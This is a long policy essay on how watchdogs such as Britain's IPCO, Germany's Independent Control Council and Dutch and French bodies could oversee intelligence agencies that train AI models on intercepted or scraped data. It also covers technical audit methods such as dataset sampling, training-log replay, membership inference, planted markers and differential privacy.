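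Parliament then created the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Its judicial arm consists of six former federal judges, who check certain surveillance orders before the BND carries them out. A separate administrative arm inspects how the service handles the data. In principle, the council can therefore consider both the interception that produced a training set and an engineer's later use of it. Britain's IPCO also combines these functions, while the Dutch divide them between the TIB and the CTIVD.

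The court's second important judgment, in February 2023, concerned the police. Laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed officers to use software that connected information from many police databases. The court found both provisions unconstitutional because they permitted such analysis too broadly. It reasoned that software can produce new knowledge about people from data the police already hold, so the analysis is a separate intrusion from the original collection.

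The seriousness of that intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The court singled out self-learning systems as a risk because they can depart from what people programmed and become very hard to check. Parliament must set the essential limits in the statute, but officials may work out the technical details in published rules.

A government could fairly argue that the 2023 judgment does not apply to training, because the police software produced leads about individuals and a training run does not. That argument is much weaker for a model that identifies anonymous writers, because its purpose is to produce the kind of new knowledge that concerned the court.

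German law also restricts the use of data for a new purpose. If the authorities obtained the data through serious surveillance, the new purpose must generally be important enough to justify collecting it again by similar means. Under the 2020 judgment, the BND would find it difficult to defend intercepting millions of private messages solely to improve its search software. It might argue that building the software serves the same purpose as the interception, which is to detect threats abroad. If the court accepted this, the restriction would have little effect, since nearly every tool an intelligence service builds serves that purpose in some way.

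The government has been preparing to widen the BND's powers. In December 2025 the broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on a Chancellery draft that would let the service store the content of intercepted internet traffic for up to six months. This store would be an attractive source of training text. Any law that creates it should specify whether engineers may train models on it, and whether those models may be kept after the six months end.

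### What European AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations, public or private, place on the market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency that built the forum model only for intelligence work would fall outside the Act. If a police force later used the model for ordinary crime, the Act could apply to that use. A company that sold the same search model to both businesses and intelligence agencies could not rely on the exclusion.

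The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is slightly less absolute. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agency could invoke both exclusions for a training run, so the real limits have to come from national law and human rights treaties that already apply.

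### A specific rule or general rules

The three countries also treat different kinds of training data differently.

| | Large public forum | Intercepted messages |
|---|---|---|
| France | Outside the research provision | The prime minister authorises the research programme's parameters after the CNCTR's opinion |
| Netherlands | No TIB review, but the minister must set an access regime | Usually a minister's permission and TIB review before collection; no exception for supporting work |
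| Germany | No approval by the Independent Control Council | For the BND's foreign interception, the council checks orders before collection; the court's limits on new uses may apply |

The best argument for relying on general rules is that they already cover new techniques. To find the Dutch practice unlawful, the CTIVD only had to establish that the services were using bulk datasets without following the rules for them. It did not need a definition of machine learning. A special provision can also become a way to keep data for longer, as it has in France.

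But general rules written for investigations can be a poor fit for training, as the Dutch duty to assess relevance shows. A service facing such a rule will be tempted to classify its project as a different kind of activity, as the Dutch services did. They then worked under their own policy until an inspection exposed it.

A specific provision is probably better for intercepted messages and other private data, if it restricts training as well as permitting it. The French conditions on staff, identity and deletion are a good start. A stronger version would also cover bought and leaked data, require approval of the model's purpose, and make the service test the finished model before destroying the messages. It should let the overseer stop a programme, because a recommendation to the prime minister may arrive after the training has finished.

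## Inspecting a secret training project

An overseer can stop a training programme only if she knows it exists. In Britain, she mostly finds out from the agency, either in an application or when inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visit. Those inspections are suited to checking an analyst's searches, and an inspector would need different records to check an engineer's training run.

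### How IPCO inspects the agencies

One of IPCO's three inspection teams covers the intelligence agencies, along with the Ministry of Defence and other bodies that intercept communications, according to IPCO's *Inspections*. Of the 393 inspections IPCO counted in 2024, 36 were at the intelligence agencies or the ministry. Those visits covered the full range of covert powers, so bulk datasets took up only part of the time.

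IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection* describes the method. Inspectors read the application to use a power, the authorisation, and any renewals or cancellation. They interview staff, look at training courses and check that the agency keeps and deletes material as the codes require. They may also review samples of the material. Judicial Commissioners now join some inspections, where they can directly question an agency about its policies and methods.

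IPCO's *Bulk powers* explains that in 2018 each agency had to list its authorisations and casework before a visit, so that inspectors could choose what to examine. In 2019, inspectors checking GCHQ's bulk hacking operations also got direct access to the systems staff use to request and approve those operations, and picked further cases there. Since 2020, inspectors have also examined the agencies' search criteria. Direct access would be even more valuable for inspecting AI training, because an engineer might not think an abandoned experiment worth listing.

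### What the error figures count

The agencies report most errors themselves. In 2024 they reported 333, up from 222 the year before, and MI5's use of bulk personal datasets accounted for most of the increase. MI5 reported 3 such errors in 2017, 43 in 2023 and 113 in 2024. IPCO explains that MI5 had tightened its audits of the reasons staff record for examining these datasets. Most of the errors were typing mistakes in the details of a person of interest or in an identifier such as a phone number.

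The jump is probably good news, since MI5's staff are unlikely to have become nearly three times as error-prone in a year. It also suggests MI5 had been missing many errors before 2024. IPCO does not publish how many searches staff made or audited, so outsiders can't work out an error rate. IPCO does publish an error rate for communications data (records such as who contacted whom), where 1,730 errors amounted to 0.5% of authorisations.

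If an analyst mistypes a digit and opens a stranger's records, an auditor can catch the mistake by comparing the details she entered with the reason she gave. The engineer enters no names, so there is nothing to compare. Suppose the engineer's authorisation excludes the forum's board about illness, but a faulty filter leaves 50,000 of its posts in the training data. An audit like MI5's would not find them. If a colleague noticed the fault, the agency might report it as one error, the same as a mistyped phone number in the annual total. For training, agencies should also report how many records and people an error affected, and which models they trained on the data.

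Some harm occurs without a faulty search. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* (Martin, 2026) describes a GCHQ method for discovering new suspects that failed because one internet application worked in an unusual way. As a result, innocent people were suspected of terrorism-related crime. In five stops at ports or airports, officers detained people and copied the contents of their devices. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A search model could fail in a similar way on messages in a dialect, even if analysts properly justified every search. The inspector would need to see how the agency measured the model's mistakes and what it did when it learned of them.

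The rule on serious errors would not help many forum users either. IPCO must tell a person about an agency's error if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. It found no such errors in 2024 and four in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Someone whose post about an illness ended up in the training data would have a real grievance but probably no demonstrable harm.

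### The records to ask for

IPCO's framework for spotting AI during inspections covers tools that help staff apply for powers, use them, analyse the resulting data or manage its retention. It also covers AI features built into ordinary software. IPCO's published examples don't include training a model, and it would be sensible to add it. Otherwise an inspector might not learn of the forum model until analysts were already using it.

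Many AI developers publish a "model card", a short standard description of a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. A "datasheet" gives similar information about a dataset, including how it was collected and cleaned. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel expects the model card and the warrant paperwork to include information about training and testing.

A public model card is often vague about data, because the developer writes it for users and may want to protect trade secrets. An inspector needs a fuller, classified version that she can use to find the actual files. She could ask for seven records, roughly in the order a project creates them, starting with an entry in the agency's inventory.

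| Record | Question it answers | How a gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | What has the agency built, including failures? | Computing time that matches no entry |
| Source and authorisation of each dataset | Where did the data come from, and which power allowed this use? | No authorisation, or one that expired before the run |
| Dataset versions and filters | Which posts went in, and which did staff remove? | Counts before and after filtering that don't add up |
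| Training logs | What ran, when, on which files, and who started it? | Missing hours, or more processing than the files explain |
| Test results | What did the agency know about errors and memorisation before using the model? | Tests dated after the launch, or an average with no figure for the dialect |
| Deployments | Who uses the model, on what data and for what purpose? | Activity by a team that no entry mentions |
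| Reuse and transfers | Which later models, contractors or partners depend on it? | A copy with no transfer record, or a model with no listed parent |

The inventory needs a more reliable source than an engineer's memory. Training a 2-billion-parameter model occupies expensive machines for a long time, and the software that allocates those machines to staff normally records each job. The inspector could compare that record with the inventory and ask about any large job the inventory omits. The record would not include training on a contractor's computers, so she should also check invoices.

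To track versions of a dataset, the agency can calculate a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one post. It should store the fingerprint when the authoriser approves the data and again when training starts. If the two differ, someone has changed the file, and the filter record should explain the difference. If the illness board had 300,000 posts and the filter removed only 250,000, the inspector would find the 50,000 that the typing audit missed.

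An inspector can check the training log with simple arithmetic. Three passes through 39.6 million posts, in batches of 1,000, take 118,800 adjustments to the model. If the log shows 128,800, the software processed 10 million more posts than planned. Perhaps the machine crashed and repeated part of the run, or the engineer added data. The inspector can ask which happened without understanding every setting.

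Inspectors should check dates especially closely, because automated systems can keep running after their authorisation ends. In 2024 MI5 found that it had failed to cut off access to a covert camera when the authorisation ended. Its own review found 10 more cases in which cameras had kept taking pictures for too long or staff had cancelled the authorisation late. An automatic job that retrains the forum model every month could also outlive its authorisation, and the files would look routine.

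The project also needs its own written purpose. IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full range of approved operational purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. An inspector can't tell from a warrant that lists every purpose whether the engineer meant to translate documents or identify anonymous writers.

With these records she can start from the authorisation for the forum posts and look for every model that used them, which might uncover a second model that nobody mentioned. She can also start from a model on an analyst's screen and trace every dataset used to build it, which might uncover a leaked customer list that someone mixed with the posts.

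Engineers could reasonably object to writing an assessment of every small variation they try, because they may try a hundred in a week. Software can record the files, settings and times automatically, so the agency could reserve the full written record for models that leave the test system or use more private data. Even complete records could be wrong, but technical tests on the model provide a partial check.

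### Getting a true account from the agency

IPCO has legal powers to demand documents and information, and it has had to use them. After an inspection in November 2023, it asked the Foreign Office for documents cited in applications for certain overseas operations. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, arguing that they were outside IPCO's remit. It was the first time any public authority had refused the Commissioner a document. The next Foreign Secretary released the papers that September, after a formal demand. This was ten months after the inspection, long enough for the agency in the forum project to retrain its model several times.

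IPCO can also use these powers to require the same information in every case. It worried that MI5 gave too little thought to how many years of stored messages American companies might hand over, so it required every authority to state the period it wanted. MI5 had disagreed with IPCO's reading of the rules, but the requirement made that dispute largely irrelevant. IPCO could require applications for bulk datasets to disclose any plan to train a model and include a draft model card.

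A formal demand does not guarantee a correct answer. MI5 maintained in sworn evidence that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man called Agent X was its informer, though one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* found that MI5 should have checked further before informing IPCO about the matter a second time. Lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to MI5's witness statements understood their duties, and had not explained them. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* that the Home Secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5.

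The same failure could easily happen with a training project. A compliance officer might assemble the agency's answer from notes by an engineer, a data manager and a lawyer, none of whom had seen the whole answer. The inspector should ask who supplied each important fact and interview the engineer rather than rely on the summary. Staff can also take serious concerns directly to IPCO, which received three new disclosures in 2024, about a government department, an executive agency and the prison service. Agencies should tell technical staff about this route, because an engineer who knew her team had ignored a filter might be the only person able to report it.

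### Staff and money

IPCO's technical advice comes mainly from the Technology Advisory Panel, which had six members in 2024, including its chair. Some members joined inspections at all three intelligence agencies, mainly to advise on technology and to learn how the agencies work. Their visits are useful, but regularly checking training logs is a job for permanent staff. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said that overseeing AI requires greater technical expertise and that limited resources remained a concern.

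In October 2024, IPCO cut costs by reducing the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's commitment from 90 days a year to 80. This reduced their combined time by 23%, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO expected no loss of service on authorisations, but it warned the government that further budget cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

Suppose the three agencies had 100 models between them, and tracing one properly took a technical inspector two weeks. Tracing them all would take 200 working weeks, which is more than a year's full-time work for four inspectors. IPCO could instead check every inventory against the computing records and trace only the riskiest models in full. Those would include models that identify people, generate text or leave the agency, and any that used sensitive data.

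Judges could help choose which projects to inspect. IPCO is building a feature into its warrant system that lets a Judicial Commissioner flag a warrant for inspectors to review. A judge who approved a broad category for capability development could flag it so that inspectors visited the first training run within months.

### Contractors and foreign partners

A housing ministry case shows what can go wrong with contractors. The ministry paid outside firms to find information about owners who had failed to replace unsafe cladding. The firms used intermediaries, who questioned 17 people in two operations under a cover story. The ministry had no authorisation for this and no policy to prevent it. When IPCO investigated, the ministry held only a cleaned-up summary of the results, so investigators had to meet the firms and examine their records.

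An agency that commissions a model could likewise receive a finished product and two pages about the data. The contract should give the agency and IPCO access to the training files and logs, including those of any subcontractor, and require the firm to keep them until an inspection is over. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel suggests asking what assurance a supplier gives about where its data came from and how open its process is. A supplier might refuse these contract terms for its general-purpose model but accept them for work done specially for the agency.

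Foreign partners are harder to inspect. GCHQ receives intelligence reports from abroad that sometimes contain confidential or legally privileged information. If GCHQ had collected it under its own warrant, it would have had to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek their approval. The Commissioner's legal remit does not cover reports from abroad, but GCHQ refers them voluntarily, and IPCO has asked the government to make these referrals a legal requirement. A partner could also supply a model trained on privileged letters, and a British inspector might have no right to see how the partner had built it.

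When the agency gives a model to a foreign service, the inspector can check that the agency recorded the transfer and its conditions, but she can't visit the foreign service to see what it did with the model. In 2018 the watchdogs of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland issued a joint statement about the gap in oversight when services exchange data across borders, since each watchdog can inspect only its own country's services. The gap is at least as wide when services share a model, which the recipient can adapt and pass on.

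IPCO meets watchdogs from the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and belongs to a separate working group with European bodies. Its account of the 2024 meetings mentions no common standard for inspecting models. A modest first step would be a shared record that accompanies each model and lists its data sources, tests, restrictions and previous owners. Each watchdog could check its own agency's entries without exchanging the underlying intelligence.

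Copies can also leave the agency by accident. Martin reports that GCHQ cannot account for thousands of memory sticks, external drives and other portable devices, some of which may hold data it obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. GCHQ describes this as a failure of record-keeping, and IPCO did not allege that any device had reached an adversary. Still, the forum model would fit on almost any of these memory sticks. The agency should record every copy and encrypt those it puts on portable devices.

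### When a breach reaches only one regulator

Section 108 of the Data Protection Act requires an agency to tell the Information Commissioner about a serious personal data breach, unless the breach is also a "relevant error" under the Investigatory Powers Act, which is broadly a failure to follow that Act's rules. If an agency lost a drive with the engineer's copy of the forum posts, and the loss was a relevant error, the agency would report it only to IPCO.

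IPCO has no data protection functions and cannot use the Information Commissioner's enforcement powers, and the Information Commissioner may never learn of the breach unless IPCO passes it on. IPCO considers itself badly placed to do this because the details may be sensitive. It also said the reason for the exception was unclear. Limiting how many people learn a secret might justify special handling, but not leaving out the only regulator that can enforce data protection law.

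The result would also depend on whether the lost model still contained personal data, because if it did not, there might be no personal data breach to report. An agency that had never tested the model for memorisation would not know, so it should report the loss to both bodies and explain the uncertainty.

Parliament could remove the exception in section 108. It has already required telecommunications companies to report breaches involving communications data to both IPCO and the Information Commissioner. The two bodies have an agreement on sharing information, listed in IPCO's *Policy Documents*, and in 2024 they jointly assessed how police forces handle covert material, finding missing data protection assessments and weak internal audits. A joint visit to an intelligence agency's training project would combine the two bodies' knowledge, though the agency could still use the national security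 exemption to limit the Information Commissioner's part in it.

### What IPCO could publish

The agencies have good reasons to keep some of a model's record secret. A hostile service could use a list of the languages a search model handles to work out which ones it doesn't, and a suspect might use error rates by dialect to decide how to write. Neither reason applies to the total number of models, especially if IPCO gave it as a range such as 11 to 50.

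IPCO could publish such ranges every year for three broad types of model: those that search or translate text, those that recognise images, and those that identify people or predict their behaviour. For each type, it could say how many models inspectors had traced in full, how many had missing records and how many the agencies had withdrawn. A single total for all types could mislead, because one model that identifies anonymous writers may deserve more public attention than 50 translation tools.

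IPCO sometimes reports a conclusion without the facts behind it. It will not disclose whether the agencies used their power to hold datasets containing health records, but says it found no failure to follow the safeguards. This is better than saying nothing, but readers cannot tell whether inspectors checked 20 datasets or had none to check. They also cannot use freedom of information law to find out, because material from IPCO or about it now has an absolute exemption.

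A recent judgment may make blanket secrecy harder to defend. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's claim that confirming a secret notice to Apple about its encrypted storage service would damage national security. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe this as the first time a British court had confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. But the press had reported on the notice since early 2025, and the tribunal will still hear crucial parts of the case in private. An agency would have a stronger argument for refusing to confirm a model that nobody outside the agency had heard of.

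Without official figures, outsiders have to guess. Privacy International did so in part, drawing on other countries' use of AI. IPCO could quickly improve the debate by publishing its blank inspection form for training projects. The form would reveal nothing about any agency's models, and outside engineers could point out missing questions.

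## Testing the model and its training records

An inspector can check the agency's records against the data and the model. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which is to read some of the posts.

### Sampling the dataset

Suppose the authorisation for the forum data excludes posts about illness, and the engineer reports that her filter removed them. The inspector can't read 39.6 million training posts, but she can read a random sample. If a share p of the posts is about illness, the chance that n random posts include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one when p is 0.1%, she needs:

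(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

At two posts a minute, this takes about 25 hours. It would give her a 98% chance of detecting the faulty filter that left 50,000 illness posts in the data.

The size of the dataset hardly affects how many posts she needs to read, so 3,000 would also be enough for a forum a hundred times larger. Rarity matters much more, and to find a board with only 4,000 posts, or 0.01% of the total, she would need to read about 30,000. She also needs a larger sample if readers miss relevant posts. If they recognise only 80% of the posts about illness, she needs about 3,750 instead of 3,000.

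A sample can also show how widespread a problem is. If six of the 3,000 posts are about illness, the best estimate for the whole dataset is about 79,000, with a 95% range from roughly 29,000 to 172,000. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a real audit that used this approach. The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a scraped collection of 12.8 billion images with text, and used those 12.8 million records to estimate how much personal information the whole collection held.

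The inspector should choose the posts herself after the agency has recorded a fingerprint of the file, so that nobody can alter the data once they know which posts she will read. She could also sample each board separately. Reading the posts is an intrusion too, so she should read no more than she needs and keep no copies.

However carefully she samples, she learns only about the file the agency gave her. The engineer could have trained on another one.

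### Checking that the declared data produced the model

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the result with the agency's model. That would cost as much as the original run, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that a developer give the auditor its training data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. The auditor can test whether each checkpoint does best on the text that the training log lists just before it was saved. Testing 1% of the data requires about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

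In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this test exposed false records that joined two different training runs, included invented checkpoints or listed data that wasn't used in training. It could not detect undeclared data, because an auditor doesn't know which undeclared text to test. To detect that, she has to re-run part of the training from one checkpoint to the next. Re-running exposed a segment in which the researchers had added just 5% undeclared text from a different source.

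Choi and colleagues also address the risk that a developer will search for a convenient false history after training. They calculate the order of the training data from the fingerprints of all the records, so changing a single post changes the whole order, which then no longer matches the checkpoints.

How much of the training the inspector needs to re-run depends on how the undeclared posts are spread through it. The forum run takes 118,800 adjustments, so a checkpoint after every 100 would divide it into 1,188 blocks. If the engineer had added undeclared posts to 1% of the adjustments, scattered at random, re-running three blocks would give a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those adjustments. If she had put them all into 12 consecutive blocks, the inspector would have to re-run about 260 blocks, or 22% of the training, for the same chance. A few dozen posts in one block would probably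 escape any practical check.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a way to choose the blocks. The developer seals its logs with fingerprints before the auditor chooses which steps to re-run. Sealing prevents later edits, but the sealed log may already be false, so the auditor re-runs steps to check it. The auditor favours steps with unusual figures and checks some of the others at random. This cut the auditing time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered training settings. When the developer skipped updates, which left few unusual figures, the audit took 38% longer than plain random sampling. An inspector who doesn't know which kind of cheating to expect should probably choose most steps at random.

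Re-running the training produces slightly different parameters even when the records are accurate, because computers round numbers as they add them and different processors add in different orders. The inspector has to allow for these differences, so a small dishonest change could go undetected.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the margin by training a model with 1.6 billion parameters, close to the size of the forum model, using software that does every calculation in a fixed order. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same numbers. The run took about five times as much computing time as normal training, not counting the time spent fingerprinting every step. With fingerprinting, training a model of that size on three passes through the forum text would take about two days on the same 48 processors, instead of about seven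 hours.

An agency can spare two days, at least for a model that uses sensitive data. Proving that a model was not trained on particular data is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Repeating every step exactly comes close to solving it for a run of this size, because any undeclared post used in training would have changed the result. Inspectors could spread the work over many machines or repeat only the most sensitive runs in full.

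Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check a calculation without seeing the data. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer's computer produces a short certificate that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. The certificate is quick to check but slow to make. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving each step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the forum run would take between five and eleven months on one processor. Proving full training would take even longer, because those experiments changed only a small adapter.

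*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to proving what a finished model can do. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model or on what data.

| Method | Largest model tested | Main cost | What it can miss |
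|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests on checkpoints (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the original computing | Undeclared extra data |
| Re-running a sample of steps (*ReplayAudit*) | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | Depends on the sample | Changes in steps outside the sample |
| Exactly repeatable training (*OPEN-1B*) | 1.6 billion | About five times normal training, plus the re-running | False claims about where the data came from |
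| Proof of each training step (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the step | False claims about where the data came from |
| Proof of the finished model's score (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main calculations | Which data the developer used |

A cleared inspector who can see the data has little need for zero-knowledge proofs, and she can learn more for less money by re-running the training. The proofs are more useful between countries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer cryptographically commits to its data and model, and auditors later ask questions about them. A British watchdog might use something similar to check a partner's model without seeing the partner's intelligence. For now, the cost probably limits this to small models or short stages of fine-tuning.

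### Testing for particular posts

If the agency has poor records and no checkpoints, the inspector can still test the finished model. A membership inference test usually compares how well the agency's model and a similar reference model predict a given post. If the agency's model does surprisingly well by comparison, the post may have been part of its training data.

Membership inference tests, which estimate whether a record was in a model's training data, usually give weak evidence about a single record. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. Under ordinary training conditions, the chance that the test scored a random training record above a random outside record stayed below 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 1,000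 records that the test flagged most strongly for one model, 287 had never been in the training data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents, tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to include, and repeated a stage of the model's official training. They then set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the documents they had left out, and measured how many of the included ones it caught:

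| Test | Share of included documents caught |
|---|---|
| No reference model, document seen once | At most 1.6% |
| Ideal reference model, seen once | 3.8% |
| Ideal reference model with a refined score, seen once | 8.8% |
| Ideal reference model, scientific papers seen twice | 14% |
| The same, seen four times | 41% |
| The same, seen eight times | 79% |

The forum model trains on each post three times, so these figures would suggest a rate between 14% and 41%. But forum posts are much shorter than scientific papers, and the results varied greatly by type of text. A threshold set specifically for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, caught 52% of them after one exposure. That is encouraging for an inspector, but the threshold was set using only a few outside posts, so the true rate could be quite different.

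A negative result is weak evidence that a post was not in the training data if the test misses most posts that were. Suppose an inspector starts with a 50% estimate that the agency trained on a particular woman's post. If the test catches 3.8% of training posts and wrongly flags 1% of others, a negative result lowers the inspector's estimate to about 49%, and a positive result raises it to 79%. But if only one in 500 of the tested posts was in the training data, more than 99% of flagged posts would be false alarms. An agency should never be able to cite a negative result as proof that it did not use someone's data.

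The method is far better at detecting a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had been trained on a set of documents. An inspector could use this to check whether the agency had trained a model on the illness board, without trying to determine whether any one author's posts were used.

The inspector needs to compare the suspect posts with illness posts that were definitely not in the training data but are similar in date, length and style. If she compared them with posts about football, she might wrongly accuse the agency of using the illness board when the model had learned medical vocabulary elsewhere. In the OLMo experiment, training on scientific papers also made similar papers that the model had never seen easier for it to predict, and this effect was larger than that of including a particular paper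 once. For boards the agency was allowed to use, the 400,000 posts that the engineer set aside are a ready-made comparison group, provided the engineer chose them at random.

An agency can also train a reference model by the same method but without the disputed posts, which makes the test much stronger than an outsider could make it. In the experiment, an independently trained reference model recovered 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over guessing. IPCO should ask for such a model whenever the agency still has the data and the training code.

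### Planting marker records

If an overseer can act before training, a better option is to plant invented records in the data that the agency must not use, and later test whether the model was trained on them. For example, she could write 20 pairs of fictional posts about illness, put one randomly chosen post from each pair on the excluded message board, and keep the other secret. If the model never trained on the board, it should predict the planted post better than its twin in about half the pairs. The chance of it doing so in 15 or more pairs would be only 2%.

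A marker can also be a long random string. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used a string of 28 characters drawn from 16 symbols, which has a chance of about 2 in 10³⁴ of appearing at any given place in random text. If a model produces such a string, the marked text has almost certainly reached its training data or its prompt. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the text was absent from both, because someone could have removed the marker by rewording the text. The model may also have seen the marker too few times to learn it, which is a reason to repeat each marker or use many.

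*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a way to mark a whole dataset with a hidden statistical pattern. A test for the pattern detected fine-tuning on the marked data across several models and raised no false alarms in 12 checks on models that had not used the data. The pattern is spread over many records, so removing a few would not defeat the test.

Markers fail if the engineer can recognise and delete them. In the experiment reported in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), anyone could have picked out the planted genetic sequences by length alone, because they were a quarter as long as the real ones. The inspector's fictional posts should therefore look like ordinary posts, with the usual spelling mistakes. They must also not mislead an analyst, so she should avoid inventing crimes or people, and IPCO should keep a sealed list of what she planted.

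The forum's owner could also plant markers. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes that publishers plant them before releasing a document. The owner could not query an intelligence agency's model, but could perhaps give the markers to IPCO and ask it to check.

### Differential privacy

An engineer can also train the model with differential privacy, which limits what anyone could learn about a single record. At each adjustment to the model, the software scales down any post's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps one unusual post from changing the parameters much, and the noise hides the small change that remains.

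The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the training method and S is any set of models that it might produce. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Now let S be all the models for which a membership test answers "yes". The left side becomes the test's true-positive rate and the probability on the right becomes its false-positive rate, so:

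true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε at 2 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 7.4% of training records, since e² is about 7.4. At the same false-positive rate, this ceiling reaches 100% when ε is about 4.6, so the formula gives no useful limit above that point. With ε at 8, for example, the ceiling is 2,981%. A model with a higher ε may still resist real tests well, but the agency would have to show this by experiment.

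The 7.4% limit from differential privacy is much closer to what an overseer wants to know than the lower figure of 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured in an ordinary model. Their figure is an average over documents and applies only to the tests they tried. The limit covers even the most unusual post in the dataset and any test that someone might invent later.

*VaultGemma* (2025) reports on a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from the beginning with ε at 2. The researchers tried to extract about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation. The model was much less capable than an ordinary one:

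| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (ordinary training) | GPT-2 (ordinary training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's team compared VaultGemma's quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy protections may not explain the whole gap, because it used an older design than Gemma 3.

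Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 90% accuracy on a news classification test after ordinary fine-tuning. With ε at 3, accuracy fell to 75%, and relaxing ε to 8 raised it only to 77%. If the forum model behaved similarly, the engineer would have little reason to choose 8, since she would give up a meaningful privacy guarantee for two percentage points of accuracy. She should measure the loss on her own task before assuming that either setting makes the model useless.

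An overseer should also ask what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. On the forum, that might be four average posts. If someone's posts fill several sequences, ε is multiplied by the number of sequences. With two sequences, an attack's true positive rate is limited to about 55% at a 1% false positive rate, and with three there is effectively no limit. The engineer could instead group the posts by author and limit each author's total contribution, but she would normally have to add more noise or accept a weaker model. Even then, the guarantee would not protect a phone number that many different people had posted.

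The inspector needs to verify that the software added the noise. She can re-run some steps or test for the planted markers. If the agency claims ε is 2 and a test with 1% false positives detects 30% of several hundred markers, something is wrong with the software or the claim. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes another approach, in which a protected part of the processor generates the noise and rechecks a sample of the other calculations. The inspector then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which may be acceptable for a British agency using equipment it has already approved.

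A model trained with differential privacy can still have an unacceptable purpose. An engineer could use differential privacy to train a model that identifies anonymous writers, and the model might work well on people who were never in the data. The noise it adds may also make a model worse at a minority dialect, because noise hides rare patterns more than common ones.

### Accuracy for different groups

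The inspector should test the search model on documents that the engineer has never seen. The engineer finalizes the model and its settings before the inspector chooses the documents, so nobody can tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues build this order into their cryptographic proof, but a fingerprint of the model and a sealed envelope would achieve much the same.

A search model can miss a relevant message or rank an innocent one too high, and an inspector should report both errors for each group. Suppose the model ranks 1% of innocent messages in the standard language near the top of an analyst's list, but 3% of those in a minority dialect. In a search of 100,000 innocent messages of each kind, the analyst would see about 1,000 in the standard language and 3,000 in the dialect.

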